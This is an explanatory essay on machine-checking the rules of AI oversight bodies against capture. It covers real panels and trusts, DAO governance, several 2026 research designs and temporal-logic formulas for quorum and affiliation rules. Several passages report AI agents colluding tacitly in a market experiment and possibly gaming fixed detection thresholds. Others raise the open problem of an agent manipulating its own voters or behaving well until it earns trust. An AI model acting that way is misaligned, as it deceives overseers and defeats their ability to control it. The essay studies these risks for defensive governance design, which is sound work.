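# Machine-checking the rules of AI oversight bodies against capture

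## AI oversight bodies, capture and machine-checked rules

An AI oversight body is a board, panel, committee or trust with formal power to review, advise on or stop the development or use of artificial intelligence. Governments have created some, and AI companies have created others to oversee themselves. Their rules typically specify how many members there are, who picks them, whom they represent, what outside interests they may have and what the body must publish. Some also set a quorum, the minimum participation required for a valid decision.

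The rules of AI oversight bodies exist partly to prevent capture, in which a body comes to serve a particular interest, often that of the companies it oversees, instead of its stated purpose. People normally check whether the rules are followed. For example, a secretary counts the members present, a lawyer reads declarations of interest, or a journalist notices an odd appointment. Some researchers propose having software do part of this work. They would write the rules as formal conditions and have a program continuously check a log of the body's actions against them, so that an attempted takeover triggers an alarm or fails. How far this could work depends first on the rules, and real ones vary considerably.

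### Four bodies and their rules

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which publishes a yearly report summarizing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts but has no power to give orders. The EU's scientific panel, governed by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), is more closely involved in enforcement. It advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the EU's AI Act, and can send it formal warnings about general-purpose AI models.

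OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation authorizes it to govern safety and security practices across the whole group. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose design Anthropic described in 2023, acts indirectly, by electing and removing company directors.

| | UN panel | EU panel | OpenAI's committee (public announcements) | Anthropic's trust (2023 description) |
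|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and term | 40 members, three years | At most 60 members, two years, renewable | Four members in November 2025; another joined in September 2026 | Five trustees, one year |
| Who chooses | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission, after an open call | Not stated; members sit on the Foundation's board | The trustees elect their successors |
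| Representation | At most two members per nationality or affiliation; regional and gender balance | One to three nationals per country of the European Economic Area (EEA); four-fifths from those countries; gender balance | Not stated | Expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise |
| Conflicts of interest | Full disclosure at nomination and afterwards; no UN employees | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence; declarations of interest | One member's recusal in his government post | No financial interest in Anthropic |
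| Publication | Annual report | Names, CVs, declarations, rules of procedure, and opinions minus trade secrets | Not stated | Not stated |

The EU panel has the most detailed rules of the four, and outsiders can check several of them from public data. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June, and the Commission lists them by name and nationality. Of these, 49 are nationals of EEA countries, one more than the four-fifths rule requires. Every EU member state has at least one expert, and no country has more than three. Liechtenstein, which belongs to the EEA, has none. This is not necessarily a breach, because the minimum of one per country applies only where a qualified person applied and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs, and the list does not show who applied.

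The EU panel needs a simple majority of its members, 31 out of 60, to issue a "qualified alert", its formal warning about a model. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and may close it without further action. A third of the members, or 20, must back a request that the Commission demand information from a model's developer. Both thresholds count everyone on the panel, so low attendance cannot lower them, and the regulation has no separate quorum. However, the panel's rules of procedure must cover voting by silence, in which a proposal usually passes unless members object in time. If the panel voted on alerts that way, members who had not opened the message could count toward the 31.

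The UN resolution specifies much less. It requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, but it has no quorum or voting rule. It bars UN employees from membership but not employees of AI companies, who need only disclose the interest. The 40 members include people from the private sector, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint them for terms ending on 11 February 2029.

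OpenAI has reshaped its committee more than once. When OpenAI (2024) founded it in May of that year, the committee could only make recommendations, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its leaders. Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the power to delay model launches, Fortune (2024) reported. By November 2025 it had four members. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general gave him the right to observe the company board's meetings, according to Fortune (2025). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The Foundation's announcement of his appointment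 doesn't give the committee's size or mention a quorum or a duty to publish.

In late October 2026, four of the five seats on Anthropic's trust were filled: Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. The trust's power comes from a single special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, this share generally elects and removes a majority of the board, while another share, held by the founders' company, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the trust's share has no economic rights and no expiry date. The trust agreement was not public in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), so outsiders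 then knew the rules for trustees only from the company's summary. The trust does publish some material, including a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series.

### Four routes to capture

Capture is easier to define than to observe, because a panel that keeps agreeing with the companies it oversees may be serving their interest, or the companies may have been right. A check on rules cannot determine which, but it can be used to monitor the ways an interest gains control of a body. There are broadly four: taking over the votes, paying the members, changing the rules, and shaping what members know and want.

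An interest controls a panel's votes when its people hold enough seats to decide them. On an appointed panel, it gains those seats through appointments, and it needs fewer of them when attendance is poor. A panel of 15 with a quorum of ten, deciding by a majority of those present, can pass a decision with six votes if only ten members attend. Where members choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, a faction that wins a majority once may be able to keep it.

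Someone can capture an oversight body by paying its members, without replacing any of them. Consulting work, a research grant or the prospect of a job can have the same effect as a bribe and may be legal. The EU panel's ban on jobs and contracts with AI providers ends when a member's term does. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). But *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, which left the fifth seat vacant. The company's 2023 description of the trust includes no waiting period before such a move. None of this is evidence that the prospect of a job swayed Cuéllar as a trustee, but a rule that only restricts what members currently own doesn't address the influence of future pay.

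A party that cannot win under the rules may try to change them by lowering the quorum, narrowing the body's powers or dissolving it. Anthropic regarded its trust as an experiment, so it deliberately let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The company's shares have since begun trading (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so public investors now also have a financial stake in the trust's choices. The EU panel has a less obvious version of this problem. It can adopt rules of procedure only in agreement with its secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, so the office that receives the panel's warnings has a say in how the panel votes on them.

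A company can influence an oversight body by shaping what its members know and want, without touching votes, bank accounts or rules. Members who see only what the company chooses to show them can serve its interest in good faith. On the EU panel, only the members assigned to a task receive a developer's documents, and only after the AI Office has judged the request necessary and proportionate. There are sound reasons for this, including trade secrets, but it makes the other members dependent on those colleagues and the AI Office. What members want is even harder to police. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The Foundation presents him as an independent voice, and he may well be one, since few people know the subject without having worked near the companies. A rule strict enough to exclude everyone with such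 ties would also exclude much of the expertise.

The routes also combine. Members in a company's pay can vote to change the rules, and new rules can hand out the seats.

### Invariants, records and monitors

Take an invented AI oversight panel with 15 members and a rule that it may not record a decision with fewer than ten members present. A condition of this kind, which must hold at every moment of a system's life, is an invariant. In symbols:

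for every decision *d*, |*P*(*d*)| ≥ 10,

where *P*(*d*) is the set of members present when the panel records *d*, and the bars stand for the number of people in it. To test the condition a program needs a record, meaning a time-stamped list of events such as appointments, arrivals, departures, votes and publications. A monitor is a program that reads the record as it grows and reports whether a rule is broken, satisfied or still undecided.

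Suppose eleven members arrive at 14:00 and the panel records a decision at 14:40. The monitor counts eleven and finds no violation. Two members leave at 15:05, which does not break the rule because the remaining nine may keep talking as long as they decide nothing. When the panel records another decision at 15:20, the monitor counts nine and reports a violation. Until then its verdict was "undecided", and it would have stayed so for as long as the panel kept meeting, because a later decision could always break the rule. If the secretary had failed to log the two departures, the monitor would have counted eleven again and raised no alarm.

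The specification is the formal statement of what the rules require. Writing one means settling questions that ordinary prose leaves open, such as whether a member counts as present when attending by video link or after stepping aside because of a conflict of interest.

Anthropic's board shows how such a choice can change what a monitor reports. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Vas Narasimhan's appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority of the board, four of seven. One of the four resigned in May, and the trust had not filled the seat by 7 October, according to loops. The listing documents promise the trust's directors a majority of the *authorized* members of the board. A monitor would have raised an alarm if it counted sitting directors (three of six), but not if it counted authorized seats (four of seven). The difference mattered because, as loops read the company's charter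 at the time, the chief executive could break a tie.

### DAOs as a test

Much of the evidence on how coded rules hold up against people trying to beat them comes from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO is a group that keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. The group votes on changes using governance tokens, which can be traded and usually carry one vote each. A holder with enough tokens can submit a proposal, which is often code that would, for example, pay an account or replace a program.

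Many DAOs then take a snapshot, which fixes each holder's voting power at a set moment before the vote. Without one, people could buy tokens during a vote and sell them right afterwards. They could even vote with tokens borrowed through a flash loan, which requires no collateral and is taken and repaid within one blockchain transaction.

DAO votes typically stay open for several days. When the quorum counts votes on both sides, opponents can sometimes do better by not voting. Suppose a DAO has issued 10 million tokens and set its quorum at 4%, or 400,000 votes. A proposal with 300,000 votes for and 150,000 against passes, but one with 300,000 for and 50,000 against fails despite its wider margin, because it falls short of the quorum. The same problem can arise on any panel with a quorum.

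After a vote passes, there is often an execution delay before the decision takes effect. During the delay, members who dislike the result can sell their tokens or withdraw their money. If the DAO has a veto authority, that person or group can also cancel the decision during this period. Unless the decision is cancelled, the program carries it out automatically when the delay ends, without any official's approval.

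This makes DAOs a hard test of whether formal rules can protect an institution. The rules run exactly as written, even where the founders meant something else, and no chair or judge can step in to read them sensibly. An attacker who takes over a DAO and passes a proposal to empty its treasury has the money as soon as the proposal executes. People have attacked DAOs' coded rules for money since 2016, and the blockchain preserves the transactions for anyone to study.

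An AI oversight panel differs from a DAO in ways that limit the comparison. Its seats are not for sale on an open market, its members have names and reputations, and whoever captured it would probably benefit slowly, through years of lenient decisions. Someone also has to record who attended its meetings, whereas a blockchain records votes and transfers automatically. DAOs are therefore most useful for studying how someone can take over votes and change rules. They are less useful for studying private payments, and least useful for studying what members know and want, because these may leave no trace on a blockchain.

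DAOs show the difference between enforcing a rule and detecting a breach. A program that controls a DAO's treasury can block a payment that breaks a rule, but a monitor that checks a panel's minutes can only report the breach, unless the panel's decisions need the software's approval to take effect. Which of the four routes to capture can a formal check detect, and which can it block?

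## What has been proposed and tried so far

Several research groups published designs for machine-checked AI governance in 2026. Some designs encode rules for the overseers, and others encode rules for the AI agents they oversee (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as trading or managing a budget). This difference matters most for capture, because software that keeps an agent within its limits does not control who sets those limits. The designs also differ in what a program or proof checks and in whether anyone has tested the result.

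### A vote that releases computing power

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) comes closest to a design for a machine-checked oversight body. In its scheme, the people an AI agent affects vote at regular intervals on whether it may run, and the vote directly controls the agent's computing power. A regulator could require this for high-impact agents, a cooperative or DAO could adopt it for its own agents, or an AI lab could use a reduced version as an internal check.

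In each period, every verified person with a stake in the agent can spend units of a special currency to support or oppose it. The agent holds none of this currency. If the supporters win, the contributions go toward computing power and oversight. Otherwise, everyone gets their units back, with a bonus for those who committed early.

The scheme weights contributions instead of simply adding them up. On each side, it takes the square root of every contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum:

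*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the contributions on that side. Suppose five supporters give 4 units each and a single objector gives 36. The square root of 4 is 2, so the supporters count as (5 × 2)² = 100. The objector counts as 6² = 36. The supporters come out ahead even though they gave only 20 units in total. The formula comes from quadratic funding, a method of subsidizing public projects, and it rewards broad support. If *n* people give *c* each, they count as *n*²*c*, whereas one person who gives the same total counts only as *nc*.

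To start the agent, weighted support must reach a floor and exceed the weighted objections by a set margin. The floor serves as a quorum, and Chandra and colleagues intend it as a protection against capture. The margin is larger for starting an agent than for letting it continue. The numbers here are invented, with a floor of 80, a start margin of 50 and a halt margin of 20. In the example above, the supporters lead by 64, so the agent starts. In the next period a second objector gives 4 units, which raises the objections to (6 + 2)² = 64 and cuts the lead to 36. The agent keeps running, although a lead of 36 would not have been enough to start it. If the second objector had given 9 units, the objections would have risen to 81, the lead would have fallen to 19, and the agent would have stopped. The gap between the margins keeps small changes in opinion from switching the agent on and off.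 Chandra and colleagues recommend that a halt trigger a pause and a review, with a fair hearing, instead of an instant shutdown.

A bigger lead gives the agent more computing power, up to a ceiling. Safety evaluations from outside the scheme determine the ceiling, and no vote can raise it. If the agent falls outside its certified safety limits, it gets no computing power, however many people support it.

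The scheme enforces the result through a signed license, a digital permit that specifies the model, its computing budget and an expiry date. Suitable chips would check the license themselves. They would not run an unapproved agent, and they would stop running an approved one once its budget or time ran out.

Chandra and colleagues list seven invariants that any scheme of this type must satisfy:

| Invariant | What it requires |
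|---|---|
| Decoupling | Contributions affect the computing budget only through the lead of weighted support over weighted objections |
| Non-amplification | The budget never exceeds the safety ceiling, and no contribution changes the ceiling |
| Breadth | The decision depends on the weighted totals, never on the raw sums |
| Two-sidedness | People contribute for or against, and the scheme subtracts one side from the other only after weighting |
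| Human anchoring | Only people can contribute; the agent affects the result only through its verified behavior |
| Attested resolution | Rewards and compensation depend on verified outcomes, not on opinion |
| Subordination | No agent runs outside its certified safety limits |

The seven invariants don't specify how high the floor or the margins must be. In the sequence Chandra and colleagues describe, the company running the agent commits to these numbers at the start of each period, so it could set the floor at zero and still satisfy every invariant. A regulator that mandated the scheme could set the numbers itself, but the model does not require this.

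The floor also measures weighted support rather than the number of supporters. A single supporter who gives 80 units can reach a floor of 80 and, if nobody objects, start the agent alone. Five people could reach the same floor by giving 16 units in total, so the formula makes a wealthy supporter give more to capture the agent but doesn't rule capture out. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the formula only partially corrects for wealth. Also requiring a minimum number of supporters would close this gap, provided that nobody could pose as several people, which the model assumes.

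Chandra and colleagues offer proofs on paper as support and report no experiment. They prove, for example, that people whom the agent harms have no reason to contribute in its favor. Their main theorem states when the agent will run if everyone acts in their own interest, but it assumes that people know how much the agent is worth to the others.

They also limit the scheme to agents with an identifiable community of affected people, reversible effects and outcomes that someone can verify. Agents that allocate a city's electricity or manage a DAO's treasury fit well. General-purpose chatbots, personal assistants, weapons and anything that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm are out of scope. These limits exclude much of what the EU panel and OpenAI's committee exist to oversee.

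Even for suitable agents, part of the scheme depends on human judgment. The company posts a bond, which it forfeits to objectors if an approved agent harms them. Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing power it used, but deciding whether it caused harm takes an audit or something like a court. Chandra and colleagues say this part of the scheme does not apply where harm is diffuse, delayed or disputed.

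The main problem Chandra and colleagues leave open is that an agent could manipulate its own voters. It could persuade them, fake public support, or behave well while its reputation forms, and then receive computing power from a vote it had shaped. This form of capture works through what voters know and want, and the company behind the agent could attempt it too. Tying payouts to verified outcomes helps somewhat, but they have no mechanism that provably resists this manipulation.

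### Rules that bind the AI agents

Most of the other designs restrict what AI agents do and don't address how people make decisions about them. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training cannot guarantee good behavior from groups of agents, so the agents' environment should make compliance worthwhile. They propose a governance graph that lists the states an agent can be in, such as good standing or suspension, and what moves it from one to another.

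Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper that shares the title *Institutional AI*. They had AI models run two competing firms that could both make the same two goods. In each round the firms chose how much of each good to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Firms in this position can collude without exchanging messages if each specializes in a different good, which gives both a near-monopoly.

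The experiment compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms maximized profit. In the second, their instructions also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion in public market data, and a second program responded with warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and temporary suspensions. The second program could take only the steps that the published graph allowed, and it logged each one.

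Without any rules against collusion, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban reduced this only to 44.4%, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average level of collusion rose. With enforcement, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The average collusion score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.1 to 1.8, with decreases in all six pairings of models. The enforcement programs issued 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

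This is good evidence that automatic penalties can change behavior where a written rule barely does. It is weaker evidence that the firms stopped colluding, because the detector and the final score both relied on market concentration and specialization. A firm could learn to keep those figures low while colluding in some other way. Total profits fell by about 16%, as one would expect with less collusion, but the fines contributed to the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may game fixed thresholds.

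The graph puts no limits on the people who write it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave rules for safe revision to future work. They also leave open the use of model checking, an automated search through every state a system can reach, to confirm that the graph has the properties its designers want.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) relies mainly on proof. It concerns Mashin, a system for running AI programs. A program in Mashin can act on the outside world only by submitting requests, for example to call a language model, fetch a web page or run a command, to a checking layer that carries out or refuses each one.

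The central property requires that a program act on the outside world only while a permission switch is on. The switch starts off, and a governance check turns it on. McCann proves that every program run through the checking layer has this property, even if it runs forever. The definition does exclude some programs, such as one that acts without a prior check. McCann also proves that a request has no outside effect if the layer denies it. The proof assistant Rocq, which verifies each step of a mathematical argument, checked 454 theorems. McCann proves two further results only on paper, including one that systems of this kind need a component whose output they cannot predict, such as a language model.

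A proof about a model of the software is useful only if the software matches the model, so McCann compared the two on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th revealed a bug in which the software refused a command that the specification allowed, because the software's list of permissions lacked an entry. After the fix, the tests found no more disagreements. It is less clear how much this establishes about the system in use, because the abstract describes tests of the running system, while the limitations section describes tests of a reference version and not of the deployed software directly.

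McCann's 454 theorems guarantee that a check takes place, whatever policy it applies. They would all still hold if a captured oversight body loosened the policy.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) sets out a research agenda with a similar division of labor. AI agents acting for tenants, owners and others would negotiate over matters such as heating, and a simulation of the building would check their commands and block any that broke the building's rules. The most important rules would be harder to amend than everyday ones. Ghoroghi recognizes that the checker can make mistakes and itself needs governing, but leaves open who should audit it.

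### Rules that bind the overseers

Formal rules for human decisions date back to at least 2005, when computer scientists wrote a voting procedure as a formal protocol. Developers have since proved properties of some DAOs' code. Such rules are rare in recent work on AI. The clearest exception is a small part of the design in *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026).

In AgentCity, AI agents with different owners vote on rules for their joint work, and a blockchain runs those rules as programs. A human panel can freeze agents, penalize their owners and amend the basic rules, which the agents cannot change. Most of the checks apply to the agents. For instance, at least 60% of the agents must take part in a vote, and software then tests whether the winning proposal stays within budget and respects the separation of powers.

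The human panel needs at least five members for a decision. No member may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type. People whose blockchain address is linked to a participating agent may not serve. Each member also puts down a deposit, which can be confiscated by a two-thirds vote.

These resemble the rules of real oversight bodies, and software could check all of them from a blockchain's records. But the conflict-of-interest rule would catch only links recorded on the blockchain, so it would miss a consulting contract or a job offer. Ruan and Zhang also calculate that bribery would be too expensive. On a panel of five, each member deposits a fifth of the value of the project at stake, so bribing the four members needed for a two-thirds majority would cost at least 80% of that value. This calculation holds only if members who take bribes expect to lose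 their deposits. Elsewhere, they list as an assumption of the whole design that enough panel members act in good faith.

Ruan and Zhang have pre-registered an experiment, stating their hypotheses in advance, but the April 2026 version of their paper reports no results. The main part would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four levels of governance, from no rules to the full system, with ten runs at each level. Fifteen hostile agents would join at round 100, and five of them would vote as a bloc. Ruan and Zhang predict that software comparing the agents' votes will catch at least 80% of such blocs within two rounds of voting. They would consider the agents' own legislature captured if fewer than 20% of eligible agents took part.

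The bloc in the experiment submits identical rankings of the proposals, which makes it as easy as possible to detect. Ruan and Zhang accept that smaller blocs, or ones that coordinate only on important votes, may escape detection. A simulation with fixed decision rules replaces the human panel, so even excellent results would be weak evidence about whether the panel's own rules resist capture.

Hardware could also enforce a rule that no overseer acts alone. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed layer of programmable checks on or beside AI chips. Chandra and colleagues would use this layer to enforce their safety ceiling. They point out that whoever holds the key for signing licenses holds the real authority, and suggest dividing it among several parties, such as representatives of the affected people. Cryptography can split a key among, say, seven holders so that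 any five, but no fewer, can sign together. Chips could require the same five signatures before accepting a change to their rules.

An attacker would then have to win over five holders to change the rules. But any three holders could block a change that everyone else considered urgent. The chips would verify only the signatures, not whether the holders signed freely or who appointed them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses related hardware for agreements between countries, including devices that both sides would vet and that would check what AI chips were doing. Some of these devices could also enforce rules, and someone could abuse that power, so the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. As of July 2025, many of the technologies involved had not yet been built or stress-tested.

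### The missing link between votes and models

Much of this work concerns AI agents and little of it concerns overseers, probably because an agent's actions already pass through software, where a program can inspect and block them, while a panel's meetings and conversations do not.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed research that combines AI with blockchains and related technology. They found that companies and researchers had explored letting communities govern AI alignment, the effort to make models act on human values, but had not put this into practice in any meaningful way. In one experiment, with Anthropic's involvement, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. Another project, Inclusive.AI, used DAO voting methods to involve underserved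 groups. But people's values are hard to combine, and Allen and colleagues see little incentive for AI companies to give up control. Some blockchain networks for AI, such as Bittensor, hold token votes on how the network is run, but not on the models themselves.

Allen and colleagues also point out that a DAO's vote cannot directly change a model that a company trains on its own computers. Developers could put down a deposit that they lose unless they prove they trained the model as the community decided. Methods for proving this are still far from working on the most advanced models.

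The survey supports the broader pattern only indirectly, because it is about who should choose a model's values, not how to keep an oversight panel independent. The missing link between votes and models still affects any overseer that depends on a company to carry out its decisions, but it doesn't prevent checks on the overseer's own conduct. The EU panel's nationality limits and voting thresholds are precise enough to formalize, but none of these projects has tried to formalize such rules for an existing AI oversight body.

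## Writing quorum, representation and transparency rules as formal properties

The invented 15-member panel from the quorum example is a good place to start, because its rules are short. In full, they are:

- The panel has 15 seats.
- It may adopt a proposal only with at least ten members present.
- A proposal passes if more than half of the members present vote for it.
- At most two members may share an affiliation.
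- The panel publishes the votes and its reasons within 14 days of a decision.
- Changing the rules takes 12 votes.

A program could not use this list of rules because each one leaves a necessary detail unspecified, though most committees could work with the list for years.

### The six rules as formulas

Rules of this kind can be written in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that a formula can cover every member or every decision without naming each one. "Temporal" means that it can refer to earlier and later moments, and "metric" means that it can put time limits on them. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy rules on groups of cooperating AI agents, uses MonPoly, one of the existing monitors for such formulas. MonPoly uses English words for most logical operators, as do the formulas below.

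| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ALWAYS φ | φ is true now and at every later moment |
| EVENTUALLY[0,14] φ | φ is true at some moment between now and 14 days from now |
| φ SINCE ψ | ψ was true at some moment up to now, and φ has been true at every moment after that |
| FORALL x. φ | φ is true for every x |
| EXISTS x. φ | φ is true for at least one x |
| φ IMPLIES ψ | if φ is true, then ψ is true |
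| COUNT x. φ | the number of x for which φ is true |

COUNT is shorthand for an operator from *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015), which adds counts, sums, averages and similar operations to the logic. The paper's main example is a fraud rule that nobody may withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. A quorum rule is similar, but it counts people instead of adding up dollars.

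The record contains events, such as arrivals, while the quorum depends on a state of affairs, namely who is in the room. So the first step is to define presence:

```
present(m)  means  member(m) AND (NOT leaves(m) SINCE arrives(m))
```

In words, *m* is present if *m* holds a seat, has arrived and has not left since. Support for a proposal *d* works the same way:

```
backs(m, d)  means  present(m) AND (NOT withdraws(m, d) SINCE votes_for(m, d))
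```

A member backs a proposal if the member is present, has voted for it and has not withdrawn that vote since. With these two definitions, the rule on seats becomes:

```
ALWAYS (COUNT m. member(m)) ≤ 15
```

At every moment, at most 15 people are members. The quorum rule is:

```
ALWAYS FORALL d. adopts(d) IMPLIES (COUNT m. present(m)) ≥ 10
```

Whenever the panel adopts a proposal, at least ten members are present. The majority rule is:

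```
ALWAYS FORALL d. adopts(d) IMPLIES
    2 × (COUNT m. backs(m, d)) > (COUNT m. present(m))
```

Whenever the panel adopts a proposal, twice the number of members backing it is greater than the number present. Doubling avoids fractions. With eleven present, six supporters are enough, because 12 is greater than 11, and five are not. The affiliation rule is:

```
ALWAYS FORALL a. (COUNT m. member(m) AND affiliated(m, a)) ≤ 2
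```

At every moment, no organization has more than two affiliated members on the panel. The publication rule is:

```
ALWAYS FORALL d. adopts(d) IMPLIES
    (EVENTUALLY[0,14] publishes_votes(d)) AND
    (EVENTUALLY[0,14] publishes_reasons(d))
```

Whenever the panel adopts a proposal, it publishes the votes at some moment in the following 14 days, and it publishes its reasons at some moment in the same 14 days. The amendment rule is:

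```
ALWAYS FORALL d. amends(d) IMPLIES (COUNT m. backs(m, d)) ≥ 12
```

Whenever the panel changes its rules by adopting a proposal, at least 12 members who are present back that proposal.

Small differences in form can change the result. If the publication formula had a single EVENTUALLY in front of both conditions, the panel would have to publish votes and reasons at the same moment, and a panel that released the votes on day three and the reasons on day ten would be in breach. Under the definition of backing, a member who votes and then leaves before the panel records the result no longer counts as a supporter, although this isn't stated in the written rule.

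Grouped counts can also hide a quorum violation. In Basin and colleagues' version, a formula can group its counts, for example to get a separate attendance figure for each proposal, but the operator returns nothing for an empty group, rather than zero. If someone recorded a decision for a meeting that nobody attended, a quorum formula with grouped counts would have no figure to compare with ten, and the program would report no violation. The ungrouped count above returns zero, so the program reports the violation. Grouping is harmless in the affiliation rule because zero members can never exceed the limit.

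Another error is counting identical entries as one. In an example from Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 at one moment and 3 again later. The total comes to 12 instead of 15 because nothing distinguishes the two withdrawals of 3. If a panel logged six anonymous votes as identical entries, they would count as one vote, so each ballot needs at least a serial number.

### Who counts toward the quorum

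At bare quorum, six votes, or 40% of the seats, are enough. Seven are needed when 12 members attend, and eight when 14 do.

The quorum keeps a small group from acting while the others are away, but it also lets any six members block every decision by staying away, because at most nine can then attend. Nine members who agree would win 9–6 at a full meeting, yet they can adopt nothing if the other six don't come. When exactly ten attend, a single opponent who is about to lose 9–1 can prevent the decision by walking out before the panel records it.

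A boycott doesn't violate any of the six formulas, because the quorum formula restricts what the panel adopts, and a boycotted panel adopts nothing. Detecting the boycott would take another rule, such as a minimum attendance for each member. The UN General Assembly requires candidates for its AI panel to commit to participating "substantially" in meetings, drafting and reviewing. This requirement addresses the same problem but doesn't set a number that a program could check.

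A quorum of ten is two-thirds of the 15 seats, but the rule could instead require two-thirds of the members in office, or of the members who may vote on the matter. If three seats are vacant, and three of the 12 members recuse themselves because of a conflict of interest and leave the room, nine can still vote.

| Quorum is two-thirds of | Members needed | Votes needed at bare quorum | Absences among the nine that block a decision |
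|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 seats | 10 | No decision possible | 0 |
| The 12 filled seats | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| The 9 members who may vote | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Each basis for the quorum creates a different opening for capture. If the quorum counts all seats, a company can block a decision about itself by giving members a conflict of interest. The example panel counts all seats, so it always needs ten members present, whatever the vacancies, and a member who steps aside doesn't count as present. Consulting contracts with six members of a full panel would therefore block the decision, provided that all six honestly recused themselves. Whoever appoints members could also block it by leaving six seats empty. If the quorum counts only those who may vote, both tactics work less well, but in this example four people could decide for a panel of 15.

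Abstentions matter because the rule requires a majority of the members present. Suppose ten members attend, five vote for a proposal, three vote against and two abstain. The proposal fails because it needs six votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the rule required a majority of votes cast, the proposal would pass 5–3. The weakness of that rule is that one member could pass a proposal if the other nine abstained.

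The amendment rule needs no such choice because it requires a fixed 12 votes, but vacancies also affect it. On a full panel, four members can block a change by voting against it or staying away. With four seats empty, the eleven remaining members cannot change the rules even if they all agree.

### What counts as an affiliation

The hardest part of the affiliation formula is defining "affiliated". The simplest definition is that members are affiliated with their employers. Suppose that three research institutes each employ two members, and that one AI company funds all three institutes. Each institute is within the limit of two, so the rule holds. Yet the company funds the employers of six members, which is enough to adopt a proposal at bare quorum or to stop all business by staying away. The six may be independent, but the rule was meant to remove the need to rely on their independence.

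A broader definition would catch this arrangement:

```
affiliated(m, a)  means  employs(a, m) OR
    EXISTS b. employs(b, m) AND (owns(a, b) OR funds(a, b))
```

Under this definition, *m* is affiliated with *a* if *a* employs *m*, or if *a* owns or funds the organization that employs *m*. The company now has six affiliated members, four more than the rule allows. Unfortunately, the national science agency of any country with several academics on the panel may also exceed the limit. Drafters could exempt public funders or count only funders that supply at least, say, a quarter of an institute's budget. With that threshold, a company could give 24% itself and route more through a foundation.

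The definition also follows only one link of ownership, so it misses a company that owns the employer through a holding company. Drafters can add a second or third link, but an ordinary first-order formula cannot follow a chain of unknown length. The practical solution is to record each employer's ultimate owner, though someone must then identify and verify that owner.

Timing is a separate choice. The formula begins with ALWAYS, so the limit applies at every moment. If two companies with two panel members each merge, the panel is in breach overnight, although nobody on it has done anything. Drafters could instead apply the limit only when someone joins:

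```
ALWAYS FORALL m, a. (joins(m) AND affiliated(m, a)) IMPLIES
    (COUNT k. member(k) AND affiliated(k, a)) ≤ 2
```

The rule can instead apply only when someone joins, requiring that at most two members, including the newcomer, share any one of the newcomer's affiliations. A merger no longer causes a breach, but neither does a company hiring four sitting members. The UN resolution takes roughly this approach. Its limit of two applies to "selected candidates", so it would not apply again if a member later took a job at a colleague's company, though the member would have to disclose the job.

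Drafters can also write a formula that treats anyone a company has employed within the past two years as affiliated with it, so that resigning the week before appointment would not remove the affiliation. The example panel's rule applies at every moment but counts only current employers, which leaves the gap with the three institutes open.

### Power, permission and obligation

So far the formulas treat all violations alike. In a real committee, some violations void a decision, while others leave it valid but get someone penalized.

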